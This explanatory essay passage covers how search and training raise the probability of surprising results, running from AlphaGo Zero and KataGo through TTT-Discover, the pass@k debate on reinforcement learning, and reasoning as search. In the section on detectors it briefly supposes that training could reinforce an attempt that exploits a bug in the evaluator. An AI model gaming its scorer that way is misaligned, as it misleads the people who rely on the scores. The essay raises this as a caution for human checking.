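AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to the program that beat Lee, learns from its own searches. A single network outputs the move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and turns the visit counts N(a) into a second set of probabilities:

π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ)

With the temperature τ at 1, a move that received 60% of the visits gets a probability of 60%. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

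(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is smallest when p equals π. It has the same form as the objective for imitating people, with the search's choices in place of human ones. A better policy then makes the next search stronger, and Silver and colleagues repeat the cycle for millions of games.

In the earlier worked example, a move with a prior of 0.0001 received about half of the visits, so its training target is about 0.5. If the network learned this target perfectly, the move's surprisal would drop from 9.2 nats to 0.7, and the next search would try the move almost immediately. Real changes are smaller because the network uses the same weights for millions of positions. A search of 1,600 simulations would also rarely reach such a move without added noise.

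AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much a policy can learn from search. After 40 days of training, its network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 with its full search, so AlphaGo Zero's network alone should win about 37% of games against it. With its own search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so the search still found a great deal that the policy missed.

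A move's probability can also fall again. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence that AlphaGo Zero played most often included a weak move. At 47 hours it most often played a sequence common among professionals, and it later preferred a variation that they had not known.

### Learning more from the surprises

*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) calls the difference between the policy before and after search the *search gap*. A standard way to measure such a gap is the KL divergence, which in the form closest to the training objective is

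D = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / p(a))

If each move's share of the visits equals its prior, D is zero. If two moves with priors of 0.5 and 0.0001 each get half of the visits, D is about 4.3 nats.

A filter that treated such disagreement as a sign of error would remove these positions from the training data. KataGo's developers instead give them more weight, a method called *policy surprise weighting*. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo's training on the *Igo Hatsuyo-ron* problem used positions with a high KL divergence more often than others. The developers had found this a mild improvement in separate tests.

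*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a similar method for a small chess program. The program draws 70% of its training positions according to policy surprise, capping each position's surprise at 2.0, and draws the other 30% uniformly. Suppose 990 of 1,000 stored positions have a surprise of 0.1, ten have 2.0, and the surprise-based draws are proportional to surprise. The ten surprising positions then make up about 12% of the training examples, compared with 1% under uniform sampling.

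The uniform draws are included because surprise can also come from search noise or outdated targets. Search noise is considerable. In a test with one fixed network, searches of 600 and 10,000 visits chose the same move in only 72.4% of positions. A short search that contradicts the policy may therefore be wrong.

Braun did not measure how much the surprise sampling adds to playing strength, but a failed experiment in the same project suggests why it might help. A controller searched less in positions where it predicted that more search would change little. The resulting policies were closer to those of a deep search for the same average amount of search, yet the program learned less and ended up 60 to 100 rating points weaker than comparable versions. Braun tentatively suggests that the network learns little from targets close to its existing policy.

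### How later networks rate move 37

The 25% figure comes from a comment by KataGo's main developer on *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. It is the probability that a recent network's raw policy gives the move before any search. The move's surprisal under that network is 1.4 nats, so a detector with a 5% threshold would not flag it. With that prior, the search in the earlier worked example would try the move after two simulations instead of 50,000.

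The two figures come from networks that estimate different things, which accounts for part of the increase. AlphaGo's network predicted human moves, while KataGo's predicts how its own search will divide its visits. The 25% is also one rounded number from a forum comment that doesn't specify the network or the orientation of the board. In a forum post about another position, the same developer, lightvector (2020), reported that KataGo's raw policy percentages varied with the orientation. In at least one orientation, the policy gave 43% to a wedge and 16% to the next move.

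After a search, KataGo makes one exchange and then chooses the same move 37, according to AI Sensei's analysis. According to the developer's LessWrong comment, modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes over that move and the next two or three, and both players had other options about equally good. This agrees with the arithmetic for AlphaGo, where a rare move needed only a tiny advantage to get the most visits.

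According to the comment, KataGo's policy also often proposes surprising moves itself, and the search then removes the ones that fail tactically, as they often do. In AlphaGo, by contrast, the policy had nearly excluded P10, and the search selected it.

### Changing the weights during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave their language models' weights unchanged and improve the prompts. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also train the model on the problem it is trying to solve. Their system, TTT-Discover, repeats four steps:

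1. It picks stored solutions to build on, using a rule like AlphaGo's selection formula. The value of a solution is the best score that anyone has reached from it, rather than the average.
2. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, in eight groups of 64. Each attempt is a stretch of reasoning followed by code.
3. An evaluator scores the results.
4. Training changes the model's weights to make the best attempts more probable.

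After 50 rounds, the model has made 25,600 attempts, at a cost of about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a the weight

w(a) = e^(βR(a)) / average of e^(βR)

where R is the score, and subtracts 1 to decide how strongly to raise or lower the attempt's probability. Suppose three attempts score 0, 0.9 and 1.0, and β is 20:

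| Score | Push when training for the average | Push under TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.63 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.27 | −0.64 |
| 1.0 | +0.37 | +1.64 |

TTT-Discover makes even the good second attempt less probable. The real system adjusts β as it runs. It also applies a penalty that grows as an attempt becomes more probable than it was under the original weights, so the original prior still restrains increases in probability.

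One task was to write a fast kernel for an operation used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. On an H100 graphics chip, the best human entry in a competition took 1,371 microseconds and TTT-Discover's took 1,161. The best of 25,600 attempts by the original model took 5,390. The researchers then removed parts of the method, timing these runs with their own evaluator:

| Training | Starting point | Best time in microseconds |
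|---|---|---|
| None | Always the original kernel | 5,352 |
| For the average score | Always the original kernel | 5,329 |
| For the best scores | Always the original kernel | 5,274 |
| None | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| For the average score | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| For the best scores | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |

Changing the prompts alone cut the time by more than half, while changing the weights alone barely helped. Only changing both beat the human record. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

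These figures also put a rough upper limit on how probable the discovery was at the start. If the original model had a 1 in 8,500 chance per attempt of beating the human record from the original prompt, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 25,600 attempts. It never succeeded, so the probability was probably lower. With the full method, the model beat the record within the same number of attempts, though the paper doesn't give the probability of the winning program under either set of weights.

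The method improved two mathematical bounds and beat the best scores in two past programming contests. However, it did worse than AlphaEvolve on one autocorrelation inequality and was not significantly better than the top human entry in a second kernel competition.

Two later systems learn without training the large model. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) updates an external memory of past attempts, which it presents as more efficient than updating the weights. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, which avoids the compute needed to train the larger model that writes the solutions. In both cases, a discovery could become probable under the prompt that the system has learned to write, even if it remains as improbable as before under the problem statement alone.

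### Does reinforcement learning add new answers?

Most reasoning models have gone through reinforcement learning before anyone uses them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training mainly raises the probability of answers the base model could already reach.

They compared base models with versions trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The mathematical tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Other tests covered programming and problems with images. They measured *pass@k*, another name for coverage with k attempts per problem.

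The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. A base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.01%:

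| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 51% |

If the only correct solutions to B are unusual ones, the training has made a rare correct answer a hundred times rarer.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. The trained model still fell behind at large k, so the loss of variety explains only part of the result.

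They then measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. The solutions' perplexity was in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so a detector using the base model's probabilities would rate them as unusually safe. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results because it covers only two problems, with 16 solutions to each from each model, and because an average over thousands of tokens can hide one very improbable step.

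A likely reason for the narrowing is that this kind of training can reward only what the model samples. With eight attempts per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' own training runs, a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears less than 0.1% of the time. Without a success, training has nothing to reinforce. Raising the number of attempts to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve, because those solutions came from outside the small model.

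*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, which typically leads from easier problems to harder ones. If practice on easier problems raised a solution's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the solution would appear in about 8% of batches of eight attempts, and ordinary training could then raise its probability further.

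The kernel experiment supports a similar reading. Reinforcement learning that always started from the original kernel reached 5,329 microseconds, hardly better than the 5,352 from sampling the untrained model, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training that built on earlier solutions produced much faster kernels than either. So whether reinforcement learning produces new answers probably depends on whether training can reach outputs that the model would hardly ever sample from the plain prompt. AlphaGo Zero used tree search for this.

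The general dispute remains open. Yue and colleagues tested models that are small by today's standards, and they don't settle whether a model trained for longer could overtake the base model. They also concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include the right solution, so calling a solution "already reachable" is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts, k.

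### Reasoning as a search inside the text

A reasoning model changes its own prompt. It writes a long text, often trying several approaches and rejecting some of them, and then answers with all of that text in front of it. This is a kind of search, although the model usually has to judge the attempts itself. If x is the question, r the reasoning and y the answer, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(r|x) · P(y|x, r)

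where the sum runs over every reasoning text that the model could write.

Return to the task of making 30 cents from coins worth 25, 10 and 1. The model gave "three 10s" a probability of 2% when it answered directly. Suppose that it now reasons first, and that in 60% of its attempts it considers leaving out the 25. After those texts it answers "three 10s" 99% of the time, and after the others 1% of the time. The same answer now has three probabilities:

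- 2% without reasoning
- 99% after a text that contains the idea
- about 60% over all the reasoning texts

For a discovery, the last two can be much further apart. If only one reasoning text in 10,000 contains the crucial idea, the final answer can still have a probability of 99% given that text, or a surprisal of 0.01 nats. A detector that reads only the final answer would pass it. An agreement check that ran the model 20 more times from the question would almost certainly flag it. The improbable step is in the reasoning, perhaps a single sentence that proposes an unusual approach.

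A high probability after reasoning is not good evidence of truth either, because a model can make a mistake early in its reasoning and then give a high probability to the conclusion that follows from it. This may be why Althoubi found that, with reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B's more probable final answers were more likely to be wrong.

One of TTT-Discover's results is an AI-written proof from 2026 with a fairly complete public record. It concerns a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955. Suppose the numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two groups of equal size, and for each k we count the pairs, one number from each group, whose difference is k. Erdős asked how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n, when n is large. The best human construction achieved 0.380927, which AlphaEvolve lowered to 0.380924 and TTT-Discover to 0.380876.

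The proof is a step function with 600 pieces. Anyone can check it by confirming that the function meets the conditions and calculating the bound. Davide Torlo, a mathematician at Sapienza University of Rome, calls this check straightforward in a review of the result. The model had the usual 25,600 attempts. In each, it reasoned and then wrote Python code that could run for up to ten minutes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't report how many attempts beat the old record or what probability the model assigned to them.

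Given the same number of attempts, the untrained model reportedly reached 0.380906. It could therefore beat AlphaEvolve's bound without training, though it could not produce a record-breaking kernel. Some new proofs are even more probable, such as the disproof of the sum-product conjecture, which recurred in seven of eight trials.

### Which probability a detector should read

The right probability depends on what the user wants to know:

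| Question | Probability to use |
|---|---|
| Would the system reach this result again? | The share of complete new runs, including reasoning and search, that reach an equivalent result |
| Does the answer fit the reasoning before it? | The probability of the answer given that reasoning |
| Was the result a surprise for the original model? | The probability under the original weights and prompt |

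None of these is the probability that the result is correct. To estimate that, a detector needs checked outputs from the same system. It needs new calibration data if the model starts reasoning before it answers, and again if test-time training changes the model.

TTT-Discover trains the model to make an attempt more probable when the evaluator gives it a high score. If a bug produced the score, training makes the exploit more probable too, so a high probability under the trained model is not independent evidence that the score is right. Comparing the trained model's probabilities with those under the original weights shows how much training changed them, which could help a person choose what to check first.

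### When people learn the move too

People also learn from the moves that search finds, so those moves can become less novel to them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether top chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, which taught itself the game without human examples.

The researchers looked for *concepts*, which the study defines as directions in the network's internal numbers that correspond to a plan over several moves. For each concept, an optimisation procedure used information from both the network and its tree search to find a direction that depended on as few of those numbers as possible. The researchers kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games and absent from human games, and if another AI system could learn it and use it to choose moves.

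They turned these concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves for examples of the same concepts, then solved more. In one position, most players would continue an attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board.

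All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after the learning phase. In the PNAS version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and stress its small scale. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than results in games, and some of the improvement could come from getting used to its style. Still, the players' comments showed that they understood the plans, even though the ideas were new to them.

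Go players have had years of such practice. KataGo's developer writes in the *what was so great about move 37* discussion that the popularity of many opening patterns has changed greatly, and that professionals who train with modern programs may now have a different intuition about moves like P10. If they play such moves more often, a network trained to imitate them will give those moves higher priors. The one-in-ten-thousand figure described players from before 2016. Researchers could estimate how far that probability has risen since then by using KataGo's separate human-imitation network, which can predict the moves of players from different periods.
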